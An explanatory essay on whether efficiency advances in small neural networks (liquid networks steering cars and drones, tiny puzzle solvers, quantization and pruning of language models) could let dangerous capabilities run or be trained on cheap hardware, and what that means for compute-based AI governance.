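# Whether efficiency gains in small neural networks could let dangerous capability spread to cheap hardware

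## What it takes to train and to run a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that relies on a large set of adjustable numbers, which a training process finds from examples. The networks behind today's chatbots have billions or even trillions of these numbers, and the companies that build the largest ones use data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Other networks are much smaller. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) reported a controller of only 19 artificial neurons that steers a car. Results like this raise the worry that a dangerous system, such as one able to carry out major cyberattacks, might one day run on a laptop.

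The worry matters for policy because many AI rules rely on tracking computing power. But the car example supports only limited conclusions. Its 19 neurons received input from a separate vision network, the whole system had 75,000 adjustable numbers according to IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), and it only kept the car in its lane. Whether broader and more harmful abilities could shrink in the same way depends first on a network's hardware requirements, which are very different for training and for running it.

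### Parameters, operations and memory

A neuron in such a network is a small calculation. It multiplies each of its input numbers by an adjustable number called a parameter, or weight, adds up the results, and passes the total through a simple function to the next neurons. A language model is a large network of this kind that works on text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the whole calculation again for the token after that.

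A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters does about 2N FLOP per token. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easy to confuse with FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens an amount of computation to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

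During training, the network predicts the next token in a piece of existing text, the software measures the error, and every parameter moves slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Then the same thing happens again, over trillions of tokens. Finding the right direction costs more than making the prediction. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model by Austin, Douglas and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), derives the cost. Working backwards from the error, the computer has to find how the error depends on each layer's parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter. It also has to find how the error depends on each layer's inputs, at another 2, since the preceding layer can't adjust itself without that. Add the 2 for the prediction and the total is 6:

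training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which makes up most of the computation only when the training texts are very long (past about 64,000 tokens for a large model). Inference, or running a model after training, has no backward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

A chip can hold a network's parameters only if it has enough memory capacity, measured in gigabytes (GB). Its memory bandwidth, measured in GB per second, determines how quickly it can read them.

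### Running a 30-billion-parameter model at home

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, calls a model "low-compute" if it has fewer than about 30 billion parameters, because cheap hardware can increasingly run models below that size. Developers commonly publish parameters at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits at some loss of accuracy, reduces this to 15 GB at 4 bits.

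A top gaming card has 24 GB of memory (NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 4090*) or 32 GB (NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*). Both cards can hold the 15 GB version but not the 60 GB version. The model also needs some of the remaining memory for its key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token of the conversation so far. With very long texts, the cache can grow as large as the model itself, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

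Real models need roughly as much memory as the arithmetic predicts. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 31-billion-parameter model that takes 64 GB at 16 bits and 19.2 GB in a common 4-bit format, plus 1.1 GB of cache for a text of 32,000 tokens. The 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB graphics card, though it takes more than the 15.5 GB needed for the parameters alone, partly because the format also stores a scaling number for each block of parameters.

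How fast would the 30-billion-parameter model write? The limit is usually reading, since the chip has to go through the complete set of weights for every token it generates. At 16 bits, a 70-billion-parameter model means moving 140 GB for a single token, as *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) works out. The RTX 4090 reads 1,008 GB a second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 Founders Edition Review*, so with a 15 GB model:

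1,000 GB/s ÷ 15 GB ≈ 67 tokens a second

At 83 trillion FLOP/s (8.3e13, where e13 means "times ten to the power of 13") and 60 billion FLOP per token, the card's arithmetic alone would allow nearly 1,400 tokens a second, so most of its arithmetic capacity sits idle waiting for memory. The newer card's memory runs at up to 1,800 GB/s, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*, which raises the ceiling to 120 tokens a second. Reading the user's prompt depends less on memory speed, because the chip can process all of the prompt's tokens together and reuse each weight it loads.

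The estimate of 67 tokens a second is an upper limit, and actual speeds are lower. How To Scale Your Model treats this kind of estimate as usually accurate to within a factor of 1.5, which would mean about 45 tokens a second. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured the gap for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. With one of these models and a short text, a slow card with 300 GB/s of bandwidth reached about 81% of the theoretical speed, while an H100, a data-centre chip with 3,350 GB/s, reached 27%. Part of the reason is that the processor issuing instructions takes time over each one, and this overhead is a larger share of the total time when the memory is fast. Speed also depends on the software. On the slow card, one 4-bit program ran 3.6 times as fast as the 16-bit original, while another was barely faster. Even at half the theoretical speed,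 the gaming card generates text faster than most people read.

A data centre can serve hundreds of users in one pass through a model's weights, so each read of the weights from memory yields hundreds of tokens instead of one. A single graphics card at home can be adequate for one person but not for running thousands of copies of a model at once, which some harmful uses might need.

### Training the same model

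Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Doing the same with 30 billion parameters takes

6 × 30 billion × 15 trillion = 2.7e24 FLOP

At 8.3e13 FLOP/s, one RTX 4090 would need a little over 1,000 years to complete the training run. The real time would be longer, because this figure assumes that the card never waits for data. NVIDIA advertises a higher speed of 1,321 trillion operations a second for the card's specialised AI circuits, at low precision. Even if the training run could somehow use all of that speed, it would take 65 years. The finished model could write 45 trillion tokens with the same amount of arithmetic as the training run.

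Memory is also a problem. *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, another chapter of the same textbook, puts the memory needed for training at 2 bytes per parameter for the model and 8 more for the running averages that guide the adjustments. A model with 30 billion parameters would need 300 GB, not counting intermediate results.

Developers avoid waiting a thousand years by using thousands of chips. The chapter works through the example of training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. One chip at full speed would take 435 years. A cluster of 8,960, at a more realistic 40% of full speed, would take 44 days, and the same cluster would train the 30-billion-parameter example in about 19. Just 225 chips would have enough memory for the 70-billion-parameter job, but they would need about 1,750 days. The main benefit of a huge cluster is therefore that it shortens training. A patient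 developer can use fewer chips, within limits, although few would want to wait five years for a model that would be out of date by the time it was finished.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a bit further on new examples, falls somewhere in between. With 10 million tokens of new text, the formula gives 1.8e18 FLOP for the 30-billion-parameter model, or about six hours on the gaming card at full speed. The card doesn't have enough memory to adjust all the parameters, and Google warns Gemma users that fine-tuning takes drastically more memory than inference. But methods that leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on need much less memory, so people who could never make such a model can still alter one.

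### What "it runs on a laptop" leaves open

The Gemma model with 31 billion parameters fits on one gaming card, but Google DeepMind used 10,240 chips to pre-train it. A claim that a capability "needs very little hardware" can refer to running the model or to training it, and the consequences differ. When running a model becomes cheap, a capability can spread from whoever trained it to anyone with a copy of the parameters. If training became equally cheap, people wouldn't need a copy, and a large developer's decision to release or withhold a model would make no difference.

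Many developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but these models aren't necessarily cheap to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, is open-weight and has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up 800 GB at 4 bits each and would fill the memory of 25 gaming cards with 32 GB each. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, so only 49 billion parameters are active at a time. This reduces the arithmetic and the amount of data read from memory for each token, but the machine still needs quick access to all the parameters because the next token may use different blocks.

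Could a patient owner keep the rest on a disk? Yes, at a price in speed. *LazyWeights* (2026) gives the time for one pass through the weights as roughly

the longer of (weight bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (arithmetic time), plus (bytes fetched from storage ÷ storage bandwidth)

If every active weight had to be read from a fast solid-state drive at 7 GB a second, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 3.5 seconds per token, and a 1,000-token answer would take about an hour. That might be acceptable for a single question, but it would be useless for a long task in which the model has to try things, read the results and try again. Any figure for the minimum hardware therefore depends on an assumed speed, even if that assumption is unstated.

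The car's network has 75,000 parameters, 400,000 times fewer than 30 billion, but it needed only one skill and always received the same sort of input. General capability means competence across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones, so the lane-keeping result is poor evidence of how small a generally capable network can be. Carrying out a major cyberattack seems to require a fair amount of this breadth, since the attacker has to read unfamiliar code, plan, and recover from mistakes. Narrow systems can also be dangerous. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz give the example of specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host, which could help someone develop a bioweapon and may not take much computing power to train.

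Heim and Pilz distinguish two effects of better chips and better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach, and the performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. The Gemma family shows the access effect. Its new model with an effective 2.3 billion parameters roughly matches the previous generation's 27-billion-parameter model, though it does better on competition mathematics and somewhat worse on a broad test of knowledge. But the largest developers get the same improvements and have more money to spend, so the frontier, meaning the best models at any given date, also advances. Cheap hardware can therefore keep reaching the level of earlier frontier models without ever catching up with the current ones. This gap matters little for harms that require only a fixed level of skill and have no good defence, but it matters a lot when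 an attacker has to beat defenders who use the best models available.

### Governing AI through computing power

Compute-based governance covers rules that track, limit or set thresholds on computing power. A rule might require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities and report the results if its training took more than a set number of FLOP. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* favours compute as a measure because nobody can train a model without it, and regulators can measure it, estimate it before training starts and verify it afterwards. Since training at the frontier costs millions of dollars and usually relies on specialised hardware, a threshold can also single out a few large developers and leave universities and small firms alone. This approach assumes that dangerous abilities come only with very large training runs, and so with many specialised chips in few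 hands. The thousand years needed to train a large model from scratch on a gaming card strongly support that assumption for training, but not for running a finished model. The article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because training compute is an imprecise guide to risk and better methods keep lowering the amount a given ability requires. Puri argues further that protections aimed at high-compute models leave serious gaps for small models.

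## Very small networks that steer cars and drones

Each of the 19 neurons that kept a car in its lane does more computation than a neuron in a language model, which multiplies, adds and passes on the result. Each one is a small differential equation, a rule for how a number changes from moment to moment. Researchers at MIT and in Austria developed the design, called a liquid time-constant network, because they wanted robots to carry their own controllers on small computers.

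### The equation inside a liquid neuron

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, began with a neuron whose state, x, leaks away unless something tops it up:

dx/dt = −x/τ + S

The left side is the speed at which x changes. The time constant τ (tau) sets how fast the neuron forgets: without any input, about 37% of the state is left after τ seconds. S is everything that arrives from the input and from other neurons. Borrowing from models of nerve cells in small animals, they gave S the form

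S = f(x, I) · (A − x)

Here I is the current input, f is a function with trainable parameters whose value rises with stimulation, and A is a trainable level towards which the signal pulls the state. The pull gets weaker as x approaches A. Put this into the first equation, collect the terms that contain x, and the result is the full neuron:

dx/dt = −[1/τ + f(x, I)]·x + f(x, I)·A

The function f now appears twice. At the end of the equation it drives x towards A, much as an input would in any network. Inside the square brackets it also adds to the leak, so the neuron behaves as if its time constant were

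τ / (1 + τ·f)

Suppose τ is one second. With a weak signal, f = 0.25, the effective time constant is 0.8 seconds and the state settles at 0.2A. With a strong signal, f = 4, the time constant is 0.2 seconds and the state settles at 0.8A. So a strong input changes the neuron's state more and four times faster, while the neuron averages a weak, uncertain input over a longer period. A neuron with a fixed time constant can't do this without other neurons, which is one reason a few liquid neurons might replace many ordinary ones.

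Hasani and colleagues also proved that the effective time constant and the state both stay within fixed limits, however large the input grows. This is useful in a moving machine because a burst of glare on the camera can't make the controller's internal values grow without limit.

A computer can't follow the equation continuously, so it advances in short steps of length Δt:

new x = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

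It repeats this several times for every input, and no step can start until the previous one finishes. A liquid neuron therefore needs much more arithmetic than an ordinary one. Hasani and colleagues list the design's time and memory requirements among its weaknesses, along with difficulty learning connections between events far apart in a sequence, and both problems later mattered for language.

The liquid network beat four other recurrent networks (networks that carry a state from one moment to the next) on four of seven time-series benchmarks. In traffic prediction, its error was 0.099, compared with 0.169 for the next-best network. It correctly identified 97.6% of handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time, while the LSTM, a standard recurrent network from the 1990s, identified 98.4%.

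### Where the other 74,000 parameters are

The wiring of the car's controller imitates *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 nerve cells. Signals pass through four layers, in order: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Lechner and colleagues used 253 connections, compared with the 969 there would be if each of the 19 neurons received all 32 input features and the output of all 19 neurons.

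The 32 features come from the separate vision network, a convolutional network that slides small filters across the camera image to pick out shapes such as edges. It reduces tens of thousands of numbers to 32. According to MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons*, the team trained both parts together on many hours of human driving around Boston. The vision network could therefore learn to supply the numbers that steering requires.

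Each liquid connection has a few adjustable parameters, so the controller has roughly 1,000 of the system's 75,000 parameters. The rest are used to process visual input.

How much of the saving is due to the liquid neurons? Synced (2020) reported that the full system was 63 times smaller than the best purely convolutional network, which implies a rival with nearly 5 million parameters. But the study also tested an LSTM with 64 cells behind the same kind of vision network. An LSTM cell has four sets of connections, so with 32 features the count is

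4 × 64 × (32 + 64) ≈ 24,600

Added to the vision network, that makes about 99,000 parameters, still nearly 50 times fewer than the purely convolutional rival. Most of the reduction thus came from putting a small recurrent controller, of whatever kind, behind a small vision network. The liquid neurons then took off about another quarter. (The same arithmetic suggests that Synced's other figure, a controller 970 times sparser than the LSTM's, is ten times too high. The ratio of 24,600 to 253 is 97.)

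The liquid controller's driving performance is a stronger argument for it than its small size. Accuracy on recorded drives turned out to be a poor guide to performance on the road. The LSTM was best at predicting the human driver's steering in recordings, but it did worse on the road. When the team added random noise to the camera images at three levels of severity while the networks steered a real car, the LSTM no longer drove properly, while the liquid controller coped well. Lechner described the noise as an "insurmountable problem" for the other networks. The team didn't search exhaustively for the best settings for each network, so better tuning might close some of the gap.

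The road tests also showed that the skill was limited. They took place on a private track with narrower lanes than public roads and no lane markings. None of the networks trained on public roads, including the liquid one, steered well there, so the team had to record a human driving around the track and retrain every network on those recordings.

Lane keeping is a small part of driving. The network's only output was a steering command. It did not handle speed, traffic lights, pedestrians, other cars or the route. Lechner and colleagues presented the controller as a component for "task-specific parts of a complex autonomous system".

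### Flying towards a red chair

The 19 neurons steered the car in a 2020 study. Online discussions of liquid networks sometimes quote that number but link to a drone study, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023), which used different networks for a different task. For a drone, Hasani gave a round number of 30 neurons in an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence on the Edge*. Both counts leave out the vision network, which passed 128 features to the controller in the drone study.

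The experiments tested whether a network that had learned to fly a drone towards an object in one place could still do it somewhere that looked very different. Human pilots flew a drone towards a few objects in a wood, in several seasons, and the networks learned to copy them. In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. It had to get within 2 metres and keep the chair in the centre of the image for ten seconds. Each network made 40 attempts in each of four places: the original wood, another part of the wood, a campus lawn, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them red.

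One of the two liquid networks was of the same type as the car's controller (NCP in the table). The other was a faster version, CfC, which replaces the step-by-step solution of the equation with a formula that approximates it:

x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

Here f, g and h are small networks that receive the input, and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. As time t passes, the state moves from g towards h at a speed that depends on f. The input still controls how fast the neuron changes, but the computer calculates the state in a single step.

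| Network | Original wood | Other part of wood | Lawn | Patio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC (liquid, formula) | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP (liquid, step by step) | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the wood, the LSTM did about as well as the liquid networks, but the results differed in unfamiliar places. On the patio, CfC, one of the two liquid networks, reached the chair in 27 of 40 attempts and the LSTM in 11, a gap too large to put down to luck. On the lawn, the step-by-step liquid network did slightly worse than the LSTM (23 successes against 25), although Chahine and colleagues write that both liquid networks outperformed the others. From 20 metres away, twice the training distance, CfC succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts and the LSTM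 in none. From 30 metres, CfC succeeded twice.

These controllers can therefore apply a skill in a new setting, which the car's controller had failed to do in 2020. But it was a single skill, and it depended on other parts of the system. In a harder test, the drone had to visit three chairs in turn, and CfC completed 14 of 20 runs. A hand-written rule detected when the drone had reached a chair, took over the controls, moved the drone up 1.6 metres so that the next chair came into view, and returned control to the network. The manufacturer's flight controller converted the network's speed commands into rotor speeds throughout. The team also more than doubled the training data by cropping photographs step by step, so that the chair seemed to get closer.

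Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2025) trained liquid networks in a simulator and moved them to a real drone. In *Evaluating Domain-Shift Generalization of Liquid Neural Networks in Autonomous Driving*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on small-scale indoor driving and tested them outdoors at full scale, with no further training. The liquid networks transferred much better than standard gated recurrent networks, which often crashed or strayed far off course. Hasani and Daniela Rus of MIT co-wrote all these driving and flying studies, so an independent replication would be valuable.

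### What Liquid AI kept

A network of 19 liquid neurons can steer a car, which raises the question of whether a few million could write software. Hasani, Lechner, Rus and a fourth co-founder had good reason to find out, because they started a company, Liquid AI, to commercialise their research. The company now makes language models for phones and laptops that are small by the standards of the field but contain almost nothing of the original equation.

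The step-by-step calculation was the problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview, Hasani explains that the computation needed to solve the connected equations grew steeply with the number of neurons. The formula behind CfC removed the solver, but a liquid neuron's next state still depends on its current state in a nonlinear way, so a chip can't easily process all the tokens of a text at once. This is tolerable for a drone handling one camera image after another, but it's a severe handicap for training on trillions of tokens.

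The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Liquid AI then used a search to choose a model design. The company built candidate models from many kinds of building block, including CfC and another liquid design. It scored them on more than 50 language tests and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop chip. The search repeatedly selected the same simple design, which had no liquid neurons. Most layers were gated short convolutions, and the rest were attention, the standard mechanism that lets a language model use information from any earlier token. Adding more elaborate blocks didn't improve quality and usually made the models slower.

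A gated short convolution turns each token's numbers into three lists, B, C and h, and computes

output = Linear(C ⊙ Conv(B ⊙ h))

where ⊙ multiplies two lists element by element, Conv mixes each token with its nearest neighbours (three positions in LFM2), and Linear is an ordinary layer of weights. B and C act as gates, and because they depend on the input, the layer treats different texts differently. Hasani considers this dependence on the input the heart of the matter, and it does resemble the way f changes a liquid neuron's behaviour. But the layer has no time constant, no differential equation and no state that evolves from step to step. A survey, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), credits LFM2 with scaling "liquid-inspired architectures" to billions of parameters. That's fair as a description of the company's history, but the driving and drone results can't count as evidence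 about these models.

Models built with the new recipe run well on phones and laptops. The technical report covers LFM2 models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. On a Galaxy S25 phone, after a short prompt, the 1.2-billion-parameter version generates about 70 tokens a second and the 2.6-billion-parameter version about 34. The next family, LFM2.5, ranges from 230 million to 24 billion parameters, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026). The largest model uses only 2 billion of its parameters for each token and generates 184 tokens a second on an Apple M5 Max, a high-end laptop chip.

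Even the smallest of these has 3,000 times as many parameters as the whole lane-keeping system. The newest text model, which the company presented in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026), has 1.7 billion parameters and takes up about 1 GB at 4 bits each. Its training was anything but small. Pre-training on 22 trillion tokens works out at

6 × 1.7 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 2.2e23 FLOP

or about 86 years on a single RTX 4090 gaming card at full speed.

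The test results for this model also show which abilities a small model can have. It beats Qwen3.5-9B, a model almost six times its size, at calling software tools (71% against 63% on one test). On difficult science questions, it scores 63% and the larger model scores 80%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it scores 7% against 16%, though access to tools such as search raises the smaller model's score to 14%. Liquid AI concludes that larger models are still better at knowledge tests and at programming tasks that take many steps. A model's facts have to be stored either in its parameters or in a source it can look up.

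Hasani argues that the larger a network gets, the less built-in structure it should have, and that specialized designs help mainly in small networks whose structure suits a particular kind of data. If that's right, the design that made the car's controller so small works because the task is narrow, and it helps less as the task broadens.

### Seven million parameters and a set of puzzles

It might seem unsurprising that a tiny network can steer, since steering is a reflex. Solving abstract puzzles looks more like thought. ARC-AGI is a benchmark of such puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the benchmark in 2019 to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, and language models did poorly on it for years.

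In 2025, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) solved 40.3% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). It ran two small networks in loops at different speeds and learned from only about 1,000 examples. A few months later, *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. It outscored most language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

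TRM works by revising a draft. It holds the puzzle x, a current answer y and some working notes z, all as lists of numbers. The network first updates the notes several times, using x, y and z, and then uses the notes to update the answer. It runs this cycle up to 16 times, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition that gave Jolicoeur-Martineau its first prize for papers. During training, the software compares the answer with the correct solution after each cycle, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. Reusing the same 7 million parameters saves a lot of memory but requires more arithmetic.

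The training set-up makes the result less general than it looks. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that TRM has a separate set of learned numbers for each puzzle, which it looks up by the puzzle's ID. These numbers can only come from training, so the training data has to include the example pairs of the test puzzles, along with many altered copies, for instance with colours swapped. This is fair, since every solver receives the example pairs, but a language model can read a new puzzle's examples in its prompt and answer straight away, while TRM needs further training first.

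The ARC Prize team, which runs the benchmark, had already analyzed HRM in *The hidden drivers of HRM's performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). HRM scored 32% on puzzles that the team keeps secret. Replacing its two-speed design with a same-sized ordinary transformer, the standard architecture of language models, made little difference. Repeatedly revising the answer mattered more, especially during training. Learning from other puzzles helped only modestly, and most of the score came from training on the examples given with the test puzzles.

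That is still impressive for such a small network. The method takes little compute, but it learns one puzzle at a time, in a fixed format. TRM's inputs and outputs are coloured grids, and it can't process text.

### From one task to many

If a network with 75,000 parameters can keep a car in its lane, then lane keeping needs no more than that, at least on roads like those in the training data. Engineers had been using millions of parameters for the same job, so the size of existing systems is a bad guide to the size a task requires. Large language models may also be larger than their tasks require, and researchers can find out by trying to shrink them.

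We can't infer from these small networks how much smaller a generally capable model could be, because their savings came from knowing the task in advance. The designers of the car's controller could fix the output as a single steering command and train a vision network to supply the 32 features the controller needed. TRM's training data included examples of the test puzzles. A generally capable model must also handle tasks that nobody specified beforehand, so its designers can't remove everything irrelevant to those tasks.

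A large collection of specialists would only partly get around this. A model the size of LFM3 has as many parameters as 22,000 lane-keeping systems, but somebody building that many specialists would have to list 22,000 tasks, gather training data for each and build something that picks the right specialist at the right moment. The collection still couldn't handle a task that wasn't on the list.

The tiny networks are much more direct evidence for harms that need only one narrow skill. The drone in the 2023 study found its chair using a small onboard computer. A weapon that homes in on a chosen object would need a similar skill, and building one would not first require a breakthrough in shrinking general intelligence.

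## How far a large network can be compressed

Developers shrink language models in three main ways. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, pruning deletes parameters, and distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The best recent quantized version of one 27-billion-parameter model takes up 8.4 GB instead of 54 GB and still completes long programming tasks about as often as the original. Other abilities degrade with much less compression, and knowledge of rare facts seems barely compressible.

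### Rounding the weights

Quantization usually happens after training. The software splits the weights into groups, typically of 128, and rounds each group to a grid of evenly spaced values. With 4 bits there are 16 grid points, numbered −8 to 7, and a simple version of the calculation for a weight w is

s = (largest weight in the group, ignoring signs) ÷ 7

q = round(w ÷ s)

restored weight = s × q

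The file stores q for every weight and the scale s once per group. For a group with the weights 0.70, −0.33, 0.12 and 0.04, the scale is 0.1, the stored numbers are 7, −3, 1 and 0, and the chip computes with 0.7, −0.3, 0.1 and 0. At 2 bits there are only four grid points, −2 to 1, so the scale becomes 0.7 and every weight except the first rounds to zero.

Better methods run sample text through the network and choose the rounded weights that change each layer's output the least, instead of rounding each weight to the nearest grid point. They minimize ‖XW − XŴ‖, where X is the layer's input, W the original weights and Ŵ the rounded ones.

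Rounding to 4 bits with GPTQ, a standard method, barely lowers a mid-sized model's scores on ordinary tests. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, tested models that write out long working before they answer, using six benchmarks of maths, science, code and logic. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters averaged 74.8% at 16 bits, 74.6% at 4 bits and 74.7% at 3 bits. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters averaged 72.5%, 71.6% and 67.1% at the same three settings. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so a difference of a point or two means little. The choice of method mattered a great deal at 3 bits, where the smaller model averaged 45.7% with AWQ, another popular method.

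Very small models perform much worse even at 4 bits. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), going from 8 bits to 4 lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 73.1% to 72.7%, and a half-billion-parameter model's score from 21.3% to 12.8%. So quantization helps more with models that are too big for cheap hardware than with those that already fit.

Rounding might get harder as developers train models for longer. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models, rounded their weights, and fitted a formula to the damage:

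added loss ≈ C × (Dᵃ ÷ Nᵇ) × e^(−P/c)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits left after rounding, while C, a, b and c are positive constants that come from the fit. The damage from rounding grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Since a and b are nearly equal, it also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Past a certain point, further training would make the quantized model worse. That would be a problem for small models, which developers train for a very long time. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute.

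*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) disputes the cause. The team tracked the rounding error through the training of released models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens, while Kumar and colleagues reached only 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the error stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, then jumped when the developers began to lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters), as is normal near the end of training. In the team's own small experiments, models trained on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens ended up with similar errors. The extra tokens are therefore probably less harmful than the formula implies, and developers can choose training settings that help a model compress well.

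### About one bit per weight

The most extreme formats in wide use allow each weight only three values (−1, 0 and +1), or about 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) per weight. *Rethinking 1-bit Optimization Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) reports that rounding a finished model to one bit per weight, without much further training, gives much worse results than training with the restriction in place. The restricted training can start from a finished model or from random weights.

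The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 2 billion parameters, trained on 4 trillion tokens with each weight restricted to three values from the start. It performs about as well as leading full-precision models of similar size. The software keeps a 16-bit master copy of every weight during training, so the format reduces the hardware needed to run the model but not to train it. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took an estimated 4.8e22 FLOP, which would take a single RTX 4090 18 years. Larger models of this type have followed, including Maple, a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters listed in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026). Its weights would need only about 4 GB.

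Using fewer bits per weight can't shrink models much further. Going from 16 bits to 1.58, which allows each weight three possible values, shrinks a model tenfold, and going to a single bit would shrink it sixteenfold. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, would still take up more than 300 GB at 1.58 bits per weight. Fitting it on a laptop would also require cutting the number of parameters.

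### Deleting parameters

The crudest form of pruning removes the weights closest to zero. A more careful method, SparseGPT, prunes the network layer by layer and adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output close to what it was. Both leave scattered zeros, which ordinary chips can't easily use to run faster. Structured pruning instead removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers, leaving a smaller network of regular shape that runs faster on common hardware, as *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

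Pruning damages a model at lower levels of compression than quantization does. Simple methods degrade rapidly once they remove more than 60% of the individual weights, according to *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction* (2026). Removing whole structures without losing accuracy is harder still. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026), cutting 20% of Qwen3-32B lowered its average accuracy from 72.1% to 71.1%, and cutting half lowered it to 66.5%. The same cuts lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 65.4% to 63.0% and 47.6%. Again the larger model lost less accuracy, but with half its structure removed, it scored only about one point more than the intact 4-billion-parameter model.

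Further training repairs some of the damage, usually with the unpruned model as a teacher for the pruned one, as *ReCal* (2026) describes. Even so, a hundredfold reduction looks out of reach. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) reports the perplexity of a pruned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain about what comes next. After one-shot pruning and retraining, it was 31 with 90% of the weights removed and 196 with 99% removed. Pruning gradually during retraining gave lower perplexity.

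Larger models may not always be more robust. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, damaged the few components that let a model pick out the right name from earlier in a sentence. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network fully compensated for the damage, but in one with 12 billion, about three quarters of equal damage reached the output. The study tested one narrow skill in an older family of models, so it doesn't overturn the general pattern, but it is a reason to test each model instead of assuming that size protects it.

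### Large to train, small afterwards

If a network still works after losing a fifth of its parameters, it might be possible to train the smaller network from the start. Frankle and Carbin tested this in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). They trained a network from random weights, deleted the smallest weights, reset the rest to their original random values, and trained this smaller network on its own. It reached about the same accuracy as the full network in about the same number of steps. When they gave the small network new random starting values, it no longer matched the full network.

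"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" proposes that some small networks happen to start with values from which training goes well. A large network contains an enormous number of smaller ones, so at least one is likely to start with such values, much as someone who buys a million lottery tickets is likely to hold a winner. Once training has revealed which one it is, most of the rest of the large network can be removed.

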